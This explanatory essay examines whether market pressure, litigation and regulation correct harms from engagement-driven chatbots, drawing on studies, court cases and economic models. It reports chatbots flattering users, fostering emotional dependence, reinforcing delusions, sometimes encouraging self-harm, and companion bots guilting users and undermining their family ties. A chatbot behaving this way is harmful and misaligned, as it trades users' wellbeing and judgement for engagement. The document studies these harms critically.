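# Whether markets, lawsuits and regulation correct the harms of engagement-driven chatbots

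## The harms, the companies and what correction would mean

A chatbot is a program that answers its user in ordinary language. About half of American adults now use one, and a quarter do so almost daily, according to a Pew survey cited in JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's technology commission. Most of this use is practical, but 14% of adults turn to chatbots for companionship or emotional support. Some users have been seriously harmed, and families have sued. Sixteen states passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026. It is an open question whether lawsuits, new laws and customers' freedom to leave will make companies fix the problems that led to these harms.

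It is doubtful that these harms will be corrected, because some harmful behaviour is good for business. An *engagement-driven harm* is a harm to a user from chatbot behaviour that also raises use, return visits or approval. For example, a chatbot that tells a man his wife is to blame for their quarrel may damage his marriage and bring him back the next evening. Giving a user the wrong train time doesn't fit the definition, because it annoys the user and the company gains nothing.

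The best-studied behaviour of this sort is *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines it in nearly the same way.

A *companion chatbot* is one designed or used mainly as a friend, partner or confidant. The definition includes use because some people treat general assistants as companions. In a British survey of teenagers that JCOTS cites, 79% had used an AI companion, and their preferred one was ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a companion by what it provides, whatever its designer intended.

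Knox and colleagues also give a usable test of harm. A person is harmed if he ends up worse off than he would have been without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. For example, a lonely user may feel better for having a chatbot to talk to but see less of his friends because it acts jealous. He may be better off than he would be with no chatbot, but worse off than with one that didn't act jealous. The second comparison matters more for correction, since few of the critics want to abolish chatbots, and some small, short studies have found that chatbots reduce loneliness, depression and anxiety.

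### Four kinds of harm

Worse judgement after flattery is the mildest of the four harms and probably the most common. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

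Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on people in an experiment described in a preprint of the same study. They asked 800 participants to recall a real conflict and discuss it for eight rounds with a chatbot, which the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things than the others did. These are stated intentions, given right after a single conversation about a deliberately low-stakes quarrel, so the long-run damage is unknown. Still, the participants were not an especially fragile group, and their personality and attitudes to AI made little difference.

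Emotional dependence is an attachment strong enough that the user lets other relationships lapse, or suffers when the product changes, as some users of OpenAI's GPT-4o did when the company replaced it in August 2025. OpenAI and MIT followed nearly 1,000 people for four weeks and found that those who spent more time per day with a chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. In *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Claypool (2026) takes this as a sign that reliance on chatbots can make loneliness worse. Claypool may be right, but lonelier people may also have talked to the chatbot for longer, and the correlation alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

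Chatbots can reinforce delusions by agreeing with a user's false and growing belief. Friends would normally express some doubt to someone convinced he has made a world-changing discovery, but a sycophantic chatbot agrees at any hour and sometimes invents facts to support him. JCOTS notes that the *New York Times* documented more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbot use within about a year. Some research suggests that long conversations raise the risk and can also cause a chatbot's built-in safeguards to fail. OpenAI conceded in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o had at times missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and called such cases rare.

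The most serious of the four harms is failure to protect a suicidal user, which became widely known through the 2024 death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III and the lawsuit over it. JCOTS cites an analysis of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who reported severe psychological harm after long chatbot use. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and facilitated or encouraged it in almost 10%. Because the analysis covered only people who reported severe harm, these percentages do not apply to users in general. A separate study of adolescent mental health emergencies found that general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for companion chatbots.

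Some failures of this last kind are not driven by engagement. When a model misses an oblique hint, it has simply made a mistake, and the company has every reason to fix it. But the company has mixed motives when the dangerous reply also keeps the user engaged, such as when the chatbot agrees that nobody else understands the user, or stays in character as a lover when the user needs a doctor.

Nobody knows how often chatbots cause these harms. JCOTS found little evidence so far of causal effects across whole populations, partly because the products are new and keep changing, and partly because troubled people often have many other problems, which makes a chatbot's effect hard to isolate. The worst outcomes are also *tail harms*, rare but severe harms that the typical user never experiences. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so a harm that affected one in a million of them would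 affect about a thousand people without noticeably changing average satisfaction.

### Three products and how they earn money

ChatGPT is OpenAI's general-purpose assistant. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists its sources of income as consumer subscriptions, business products, fees from outside developers who use its models, and advertising. The advertising is new. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) said the company would test ads on the free version and on Go, an $8-a-month plan, but keep them off more expensive plans. By the end of August, ad sales were running at $1 billion a year. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cites the finance chief as saying the rate reached $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, though a rate taken from a shopping holiday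 may not last. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told investors to expect $100 billion of ad revenue in 2030.

Character.AI lets people chat with AI characters, many of them modelled on familiar fictional ones. It earns money from subscriptions and, since mid-2025, from ads inside the app. The company is bankrupt, and its chief executive told the bankruptcy court in a sworn declaration that the app has about 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of 120 minutes a day on it (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*). In August 2026, subscriptions brought in $2.8 million and ads $2.5 million. The app may well survive the bankruptcy, because the winning bidder at auction intends to keep it running if the court approves the sale, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

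Replika offers each user a single lasting companion, which its website describes as "always on your side". It earns money from subscriptions and small in-app purchases, such as clothes for the companion's avatar. Claypool cites a business-school case study in which the company's own research found that heavy users tended to be struggling with problems such as bipolar disorder, trauma, terminal illness or divorce. Replika considered becoming a mental health app but decided against it. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, spoke of the "health and PR risks of catering to people on the edge".

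Businesses that depend on attention usually want more of it, but every chatbot reply uses computing power, so each extra hour of use costs the company money. A flat-fee subscriber who talks all night is less profitable that night than one who asks two questions and logs off. On an ad-funded plan, the company can show more ads during the longer conversation. In-app purchases fall somewhere in between, because the extra time earns nothing directly but may deepen the user's attachment and lead to another purchase.

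Character.AI's users averaged two hours a day on the service, which made it attractive to advertisers but also expensive to run. The company spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). That is about $7 million a month, against revenue of $5.3 million in August. Across 12 million users, it comes to roughly 58 cents of computing and 44 cents of revenue per person per month, before salaries and legal fees.

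A company that sells subscriptions still has a motive to foster overuse, because it needs customers to renew, and people renew out of habit and attachment as well as satisfaction. OpenAI has pledged that "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." It has also said that it tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because return visits show that the product is useful. Sometimes they do, but dependent users also return daily, and the figure does not distinguish them from users who find the product useful.

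People's approval can shape a chatbot even when nobody is thinking about revenue. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If raters prefer replies that agree with them, training makes the model more likely to agree with users. JCOTS points out that design features can be harmful even when the developer intends no harm.

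### Correction as a chain of five links

For outside pressure to make a chatbot safer, five things have to happen in turn:

1. Someone notices the harm.
2. Someone traces it to the product, and not only to the user's illness, family or bad luck.
3. The harm costs the company something, such as customers, damages, fines or investors.
4. The company answers with a change in design, and not just a payout or a press release.
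5. The change reduces the harm.

The whole chain is less likely to hold than any single link. If each link held four times out of five, independently of the others, the chain would hold about one time in three.

Different harms are also hard to correct for different reasons. Flattery that spoils a user's judgement is hard to notice. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the sycophantic replies as better. A suicide is noticed at once, but people then dispute whether the chatbot caused it, because the person was often in distress beforehand. Relatives may spot a delusion that the user cannot. A dependent user may know what is happening and keep paying, in which case the harm doesn't show up in the company's sales figures.

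Each later section covers evidence on some of these links. Experiments on users are mainly evidence about noticing, lawsuits about tracing and cost, and new statutes about cost and redesign. Measurements of newer models help show whether redesign worked.

### Defect or selling point

On one view, these are ordinary defects that companies are already fixing. OpenAI's account of 2025 fits this view. After an update made its model too agreeable, the company withdrew the update and changed how it used feedback. It also added reminders to take breaks during long sessions and consulted more than 90 physicians on how to judge difficult conversations. The commercial argument for this view is reasonable, since a user whom ChatGPT really helps will want more of it and subscribe for years. A company that plans beyond the current quarter should therefore want its users to do well.

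The opposing view is that the trait that makes the product harmful also makes it sell. Claypool calls AI companions "unsafe and defective" when they substitute for human relationships, and argues that companies have a strong incentive to exploit their most harmful properties. Cheng and colleagues, who are academics and not campaigners, similarly argue that developers have little reason to curb sycophancy because it drives engagement. Knox and colleagues compare this with handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit. Measuring how readily the smoker takes it would miss his wish to quit.

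Much of the dispute depends on whether a company can remove the harmful behavior without losing customers. If a warm chatbot that sometimes disagrees sells as well as a flattering one, the fix is cheap and fairly mild pressure should be enough. If sales fall when the flattery goes, the pressure has to outweigh the lost revenue for as long as competitors are free to flatter. This is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between an office tool and a companion app.

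### What a court case establishes

Much of the public record on these harms comes from litigation, and the stages of a lawsuit prove very different amounts.

An *allegation* is an untested claim in a complaint, written by one side's lawyers. *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (CBS News, 2026) therefore says that families "claimed" their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform. A *settlement* ends a suit by agreement, usually for money and without any admission of fault. Character.AI settled several such suits in early 2026 (Harrison Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026). A settlement shows that the company preferred paying to continuing the case, which may be true even if it did nothing wrong.

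A *ruling* is a judge's decision on a question of law or procedure. When a US judge refuses to dismiss a case at the outset, the judge generally assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides only that they would justify a suit. A *verdict* is a jury's finding after both sides have presented evidence and questioned each other's witnesses. In a civil case, the jury normally has to find only that the claim is more likely true than not.

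Most of the record on chatbots is allegations and settlements, which are much better evidence that these harms have become costly to companies than that the chatbots caused them.

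## The case that these are ordinary product defects

A company has a reason to prevent a harm once the harm costs it money. People who expect chatbots to improve as other products do all rely on this incentive, though they disagree about who should impose the cost. The Consumer Federation of America, in *The People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), compares a harmful chatbot to a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails to open, and wants the law to hold the maker responsible. Free-market writers would rely more on customers. Economists have described fairly precisely when each approach should work.

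### When reputation is enough

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the fear of losing customers keeps a company honest. They assumed that managers care only about money and that no court enforces promises about quality, so a cheated customer can only stop buying. Customers in the model also talk to one another, so a company that cheats one loses them all.

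Suppose that honest dealing earns a company a profit of *π* every year. By charging the usual price for a worse product, it could earn an extra *G* for one year, after which its customers would leave for good. At an annual interest rate of *r*, the future profits it would give up are worth *π*/*r*. In simplified form, the condition for keeping quality high is:

*G* < *π*/*r*

For example, a company that earns $10 million a year, at an interest rate of 10%, stands to lose future profits worth $100 million today. It will cheat only if a year of cheating brings in more than $100 million extra. A company that only breaks even has no future profits to lose, so it will cheat for any gain. Fierce price competition can therefore remove the reason to be honest. Buyers may need to pay somewhat more than cost to get quality they can't check in advance.

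Cheating is also more tempting when customers are slow to find out. If they took five years, an extra $16 million or so a year would be enough to make cheating pay in this example. Klein and Leffler note that the temptation also grows when buyers forget, or when new, uninformed buyers keep arriving.

Chatbots fit the theory well in some respects. People use them often and subscribe by the month, so a dissatisfied customer can leave within weeks. Several rivals offer much the same service. OpenAI's plans for advertising give it a lot of future business to protect. Huddleston's post for the libertarian Cato Institute, *No, We Shouldn't Ban AI Chatbots*, cites the parental controls that Meta and OpenAI have announced as a sign that companies are already responding.

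Some evidence also suggests that customers dislike heavy flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Some consulted an ordinary chatbot, and others used one the researchers had told to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic version less useful and enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this last difference is weak. The researchers also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no rise in sycophancy over time.

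They conclude that market forces are not pushing towards more sycophancy. But they add that existing models may already flatter about as much as users like, in which case the market would keep flattery from growing but not reduce it. Also, unlike someone deciding how to invest, someone who has just quarrelled with his wife may not mainly want a good answer.

### Making the company pay for the harm

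Reputation protects buyers only if they can find out what they are buying. Shavell (2005) explains why in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economic theory of accident law. If buyers can see how risky each company's product is, they add the expected harm to the price and choose the product with the lowest total. Companies then take proper care even without liability. If buyers know only the average risk across the industry, a careful company can't charge more for its care, so no company takes any.

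Liability can fix this by moving the cost of the harm to the company. Suppose that a precaution costs *x* and lowers the probability of an accident from *p* to *p′*, and that an accident does harm *h*. A company that must pay for all the harm will take the precaution whenever:

*x* < (*p* − *p′*)*h*

Suppose a small chatbot company faces a 3% chance each year of causing a death, for which it would owe $10 million. A better system for detecting suicidal users would cut the chance to 1%. This would save the company $200,000 a year on average, so it will install the system if it costs less than that. The system is also worth its cost to society below that price, so the company makes the right choice while caring only about money. If it can choose how much to spend on precautions, it picks the amount *x* that minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *p*(*x*) is the chance of a death and *h* is the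 damages it would owe.

Shavell shows that this result holds under *strict liability*, where the company pays for any harm it causes, and under *negligence*, where it pays only if it took less care than it should have. Negligence is harder for courts to apply, because they must work out how much care was appropriate. It also leaves the harm that occurs despite appropriate care out of the price, so people buy too much of the product.

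Calabresi's early work used the idea of a "least-cost avoider", the party who can prevent an accident most cheaply. For chatbots that is plausibly the company, which can change the model for all users at once, while each family would have to supervise its own child's conversations.

Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem applies this reasoning to companion chatbots. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* (2026) summarises the proposal, under which judges would let users sue over a *design defect*, a design flaw that makes a product unreasonably dangerous, or over a failure to warn. In a TechRadar interview, *Regulation by litigation is often overlooked as a regulatory tool*, Gordon-Tapiero suggests that courts may come to treat emotional dependency itself as a defect. Gordon-Tapiero also mentions *unjust enrichment*, a doctrine that lets a court make a company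 hand over profits it made unfairly at others' expense. This remedy could suit engagement-driven harm particularly well, because it removes the extra profit even when the harm is hard to value.

The threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to act before they lose in court. In *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, Calvert (2026) expects more suits, partly because law firms are building practices around them, and advises companies to take precautions, as some already have. But Calvert notes that two large questions remain open: whether a chatbot counts as a product, and whether the First Amendment protects what it writes.

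### When the company misleads its customers

Customers can't punish poor quality if the seller has misled them about it. Consumer protection law penalises false claims and lets the state sue when no single customer has the money or evidence to do it. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) reports that Pennsylvania announced a suit against Character.AI in May 2026, alleging that the company falsely presented a chatbot as a licensed mental health professional. People who think they are talking to a qualified therapist may trust advice they would otherwise question, so correcting the claim helps them judge the product.

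Regulators can also find out things that customers can't. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered Character.AI, OpenAI and five other companies to explain how they monitor their chatbots' negative effects, according to Reason's *Lawmakers Want To Shield Kids From AI Chatbots* (2025). Regulators can do much of this without new legislation. *How Existing Laws Apply to AI Chatbots for Kids and Teens*, a post by the privacy group EPIC, introduces a guide to the consumer protection and privacy laws that already cover chatbots.

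### Pressure from businesses

Businesses that buy chatbots may press for safety even if individual users never complain. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website isn't the one being flattered, and it may lose money if the chatbot misinforms a customer. The bank can test several models before buying and write its requirements into the contract.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells mainly to such customers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune (2023) that many early customers were businesses that cared a lot about the model not behaving unpredictably or making up facts. Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, a summary of a WIRED report, quotes the company's president making a broader claim, "No one says 'we want a less safe product'", and reports that more than 300,000 startups, developers and companies use Claude. Both Amodeis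 have an obvious interest in saying this, but Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* also credits the company's emphasis on safety with helping it win over big business. If a developer uses the same model for its consumer chatbot, ordinary users may benefit from what the businesses demanded.

Some companies control things a chatbot maker can't easily do without. Apple and Google can remove an app from their stores. Advertisers, who provide much of Character.AI's revenue, can leave if they don't want their brands next to conversations about self-harm. Investors and partners may worry about being sued, because the Character.AI suits that Calvert describes also named Google and two of the startup's founders.

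An insurer that covers a chatbot company has to pay the damages the company owes, so it has an interest in preventing them. It can charge a careless company more, or refuse cover until the company adds safeguards. This works best when the insurer can see how careful the company is. Otherwise, Shavell notes, insurance weakens the company's incentive to take care, though it does not eliminate it.

### What heavy regulation could cost

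Several supporters of ordinary correction argue that early regulation would take away benefits along with harms. The best studied of these benefits is comfort for lonely people. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) compared people who spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale after a chat with either the AI or the stranger, didn't change significantly after YouTube, and rose by about 5 points among people who did nothing.

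The groups were small, with 54 people talking to the AI and 46 to a stranger. The researchers had excluded about half of their recruits, mostly because of one confusing question, but the results held when they included those people. In another experiment, the AI companion kept reducing loneliness over a week. Participants also underestimated how much the chatbot would help them, so warnings could deter some people who would benefit.

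The evidence on mental illness is more mixed. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The study had no comparison group, so nobody can tell what would have happened to those 30 or so students without Replika, but even a few lives saved would matter a great deal.

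Reason describes a study of women with anxiety disorders in Ukrainian conflict zones. Scores on two symptom scales fell by 30% and 35% among women who used a chatbot called Friend every day, and by 45% and 50% among those who had psychotherapy three times a week. The therapy worked better, but many people can't get it. Ambrose, an analyst at the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), notes that shortages of mental health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans.

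Other findings are less favourable. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a research review, cites a study in which daily texting with a human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot did. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being.

Ambrose worries most that companies will overreact to vague legal duties to prevent "harm". To avoid lawsuits, they might make it harder for children, and perhaps for everyone, to get useful information about suicide or eating disorders. The theory of accident law partly supports this worry. A company that pays for all the harm its chatbot does, but earns only a subscription fee from a user it helps greatly, may take precautions that do users more harm than good. But Ambrose accepts narrower rules, such as requiring chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services.

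R Street Institute's *Rising concerns over AI chatbots prompt legislative action* quotes Adam Thierer, who expects conflicting state laws to limit competition. If he is right, dissatisfied customers would have fewer alternatives.

Not everyone on this side considers sycophancy a defect. Ambrose argues that removing it would take away the reason many people use chatbots, and would rather let parents restrict it through settings. If that is right, companies are unlikely to lose enough customers over sycophancy to make them remove it.

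### What has to be true

Each of these forces can fail if its assumptions do not hold. There are five main ones:

- Quality is visible. Reputation works only if users recognise a bad answer. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show that a company may flatter users precisely in order to protect its reputation. In their model, the company gains nothing from agreement itself and only wants its chatbot to seem as reliable as advertised. If users check surprising answers much more often than expected ones, it does best by shifting some answers towards what they already believe.
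- Buyers are informed. They need to know how risky each company's product is, including tail harms and costs that will fall on their future selves. Business customers, advertisers and insurers also need to know what happens to users, and to lose something when it goes badly.
- Causation is provable. OpenAI disputes what caused the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, whose parents are suing it, and points to his earlier problems. For milder harms, a lawsuit may cost more than the victim could recover, so nobody sues.
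- The defendant can pay. Damages beyond what a company and its insurers can pay give it no further reason to take care.
- There is enough time. Thierer expects court challenges to the stricter chatbot laws to take years. A company can release several new models in that time, and each may reach millions of people before a court has ruled on the first.

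## Why markets can underprotect chatbot users

A market can fail its customers even when companies are honest and people are free to leave. This could happen with chatbots if users give too little weight to harm that comes later, if they use a product mainly because everyone else does, or if the harm is so rare that hardly anyone sees a reason to leave.

### Harm that comes later

An *internality* is a harm that people do to their future selves and don't fully consider when they make a choice. A man may enjoy hearing from a chatbot that he was right about a quarrel with his wife, while the damage to his marriage builds up over months. He may give that damage less weight now than he will later wish he had.

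A hypothetical example shows how competition can make this worse. Let *s* be the amount of validation a chatbot gives. The user gets immediate pleasure of 10*s* − *s*², so each extra unit pleases him less than the one before. Later he suffers harm of 6*s*. When he chooses a chatbot, he counts only a fraction *β* of that harm, here 0.5.

His true welfare is the pleasure minus all of the harm:

(10*s* − *s*²) − 6*s* = 4*s* − *s*²

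This is highest at *s* = 2, where it equals 4. But he chooses by the value he perceives, which includes only half of the harm:

(10*s* − *s*²) − 0.5 × 6*s* = 7*s* − *s*²

This is highest at *s* = 3.5, where his true welfare is only 1.75.

Competing companies supply a chatbot set at 3.5 because that setting wins the customer. He thinks a chatbot set at 2 is worth 10 to him and one set at 3.5 is worth 12.25, so if they cost the same, he takes the more flattering one. The company offering the less harmful chatbot would have to charge 2.25 less to keep him. He switches to the more harmful product even though nobody has deceived him and he can switch whenever he likes.

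The size of the loss depends on *β*. A user who counted all of the later harm would choose 2, and the market would serve him well. A user who counted a third of it would choose 4 and have zero welfare. Anyone who counts less than a third would be better off with no chatbot.

A charge of 3 for each unit of validation corrects the problem in this example, because 3 is the part of the harm per unit that the user ignores. The value he perceives falls to 4*s* − *s*², so he chooses 2 and his welfare returns to 4. This assumes that the government gives the money back to users, since he would otherwise be 6 poorer. Making the company compensate him for all of the harm would also lead him to choose 2. The price of each unit would rise by 6, and he would discount the later harm and the later compensation equally, so they would cancel out.

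In practice, no regulator can measure validation in units, and users differ in how much of the harm they already take into account. Under the same charge, someone who already counted all of it would cut back from 2 units to 0.5. His welfare would fall from 4 to 1.75, a loss equal to the other user's gain from the charge.

### How much people overuse social media

Researchers have measured internalities more carefully for social media than for chatbots. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports a 2020 experiment in which about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

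The researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group, which suggests that part of the use was habit.

Other participants got a tool for setting daily limits on their own use. 89% used the tool, though nobody paid them to, and their daily use fell by 22 minutes. On average they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep it for three more weeks. This is good evidence of a self-control problem, because people who expected to stop when they wanted to would not pay for a tool that made them stop.

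Allcott and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate that people would spend 31% less time on these apps, or 48 fewer minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. The effect varied widely, from less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants to more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones.

People can overuse a product and still be better off with it than without it. The researchers put the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across all American users. But other estimates suggest that a single platform can be worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users. The user in the worked example also benefits overall, gaining 1.75 even from a badly designed chatbot. Allcott and colleagues found that cutting back for a few weeks improved participants'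 concentration, but they found no significant effect on happiness, depression or anxiety.

The participants volunteered through Facebook advertisements, so they may not be typical, although adjusting the sample to match the US population made the estimated problem larger. The researchers also guided participants through setting their limits. A tool that people had to find themselves would probably have had a smaller effect.

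If people will pay for self-control, companies have a reason to sell it, for example as a chatbot setting that makes the model argue back. But people who underestimate their problem will buy too little help, and the participants consistently underestimated how much they would use the apps in future. Most large platforms and phones already include tools for limiting screen time, but few people use them, partly because companies put them deep in the settings menus.

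### When a company mistakes engagement for satisfaction

A company that wants to please its users can also misjudge what they want if it relies on what they do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate this with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest eats nearly all of them, so the host refills the bowl. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping the host would take them away. The host would be much less likely to make this mistake with a bowl of salad.

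Their paper presents a theoretical model and has no data on real users. It treats a person as two selves looking at a stream of items such as posts or videos. The reflective self gets an average value of *v* from each item until it has had enough. After each item, there is a probability *q* that it still wants more. Each item takes time that would be worth *W* to the person if spent on something else. The impulsive self moves on to the next item with probability *p*, whether or not the reflective self has had enough.

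If the person visits at all, the average length of a session, *T*, is:

*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

The average net benefit to the reflective self, *S*, is:

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Each formula starts with the part of the session that the person wanted. The rest covers the time after that, when he gains nothing and loses *W* per item. Suppose that *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, so that the reflective self wants five items on average. As the content becomes harder to put down, the session gets longer and the benefit shrinks:

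| Probability that impulse carries the user on (*p*) | Items per session (*T*) | Net benefit to the user (*S*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4/5 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

If *p* rises any further, the person expects visiting to leave them worse off and stops altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to an addict going "cold turkey". The company sees sessions double in length, which looks like success, and then loses the customer without warning. It therefore learns that something is wrong only after the product has become worthless to that customer.

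Longer sessions can also come from better content. If *p* is zero and *q* rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the session again lasts ten items, but the net benefit is 10 instead of zero. A company that looks only at session length can't tell these two products apart. It would need other evidence, such as people's later reports of whether they were glad they spent the time.

The model has only one platform, so it may overstate how bad the outcome is. With competition, users who can predict that they would overuse a chatbot could choose a less tempting one. The model also fits companion chatbots better than requests for something like a recipe, because a conversation with a companion has no natural end.

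### Whether chatbots create internalities

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that what people want from a chatbot can differ from what does them good. The researchers asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed emotion and tried to build a relationship.

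After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people with a warm version were about 6 points sadder when their conversations ended and about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship. The warm versions had no measurable effect on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general well-being.

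Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as liking their chatbot less over time while becoming more attached to it. Random fluctuations alone could produce a similar figure, because the study sorted people into four groups by whether their liking and attachment rose or fell. The comparison between chatbot versions is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person became more attached while liking the chatbot less. When the conversations were also about personal and emotional topics, there was about one more for every 11 people.

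These results support only part of the worked example. People's wish to continue diverged from their enjoyment, as the theory requires, but warmth did no measurable harm within a month. The main loss may have been time that people could have spent on something better. *Frictionless Love* (2026) reports worse signs among people who already use AI companions, including distraction, stress and patterns that resemble behavioural addiction. But these are associations, and people with such problems may be more likely to seek out a companion.

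The best objection is that users may recognize and discount flattery. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, an ordinary chatbot gave people 63% more arguments for what they were already inclined to do than against it. But people with opposite initial inclinations made more similar choices when they consulted the chatbot than when they had none, a result that 82% of the 249 experts surveyed had not expected. The chatbot also made people's answers more accurate when there was a correct one. If users discount flattery and keep the useful information, the later harm may be small, though this may not apply to people who talk to a companion chatbot for comfort, since they may not be making a decision.

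### Products that people use but wish did not exist

People can also get stuck with a product when each person's choice depends on everyone else's. In a *collective trap*, each party goes along with something that they would all like to end for everyone. For example, a student who dislikes Instagram may stay on it because they would dislike being the only one not on it even more.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, tested for this with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much each student would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told students that they would later draw an offer at random and give it only to those whose answers showed they would accept it. They then asked how much students would pay, or need to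 be paid, to have all participating students at their university give up the platform together.

| Average for a four-week break | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment that users demanded to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Amount that users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| The same, including students who don't use the platform | $43 | $9 |

People can value access to a platform while others use it, yet prefer that nobody did. Judging by the payments they demanded to quit, about 90% of users put a positive value on access while others stayed, which alone would suggest that the product makes people happy. But when the offer to pay users to quit covered everyone, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users valued the platform negatively. Among users who wished the platform did not exist, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying, cited by 76% on Instagram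 and 40% on TikTok.

The result for TikTok depends somewhat on how the researchers asked. In a survey, only 33% of its users said they would prefer a world without it, while 60% were willing to pay to switch it off. For Instagram, the figures were 57% in the survey and 46% from the payment question. College students may also fear missing out more than older adults do. Still, both methods found many users who would prefer a world without the platform, which undermines the argument that customers who stay must be satisfied. When it is hard for users to leave a product on their own, low *churn*, the rate at which they stop using or paying for it, is weak evidence that they are glad it exists.

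Chatbots are much less likely to create this sort of trap. TikTok is worth less to a user whose friends have left, but ChatGPT answers a question just as well if none of them use it. Bursztyn and colleagues included a maps app for comparison, and only 5% of students said they would prefer a world without it. A general assistant is closer to the maps app than to Instagram. A companion chatbot depends even less on other people, since the user's friends may not know about it.

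Schoolwork could be an exception, because students compete with one another. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked about 2,000 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain what they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their teenager. Parents would pay much more if they thought many other teenagers were using AI. An earlier version, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), found that telling parents about possible harms didn't reduce what they would pay, but made them more supportive of banning AI in schools. This looks like a trap, though it concerns falling behind at school rather than emotional dependence.

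A companion chatbot can make leaving painful even if nobody else uses it. Bursztyn and colleagues note that a social media company can increase demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product, as TikTok does by hiding comments from anyone without an account. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that claimed to need them and called the relationship irreplaceable. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure it that she loved it. When another woman's parents did not support her trip to a concert, her companion suggested that they might not understand how precious such experiences were to her.

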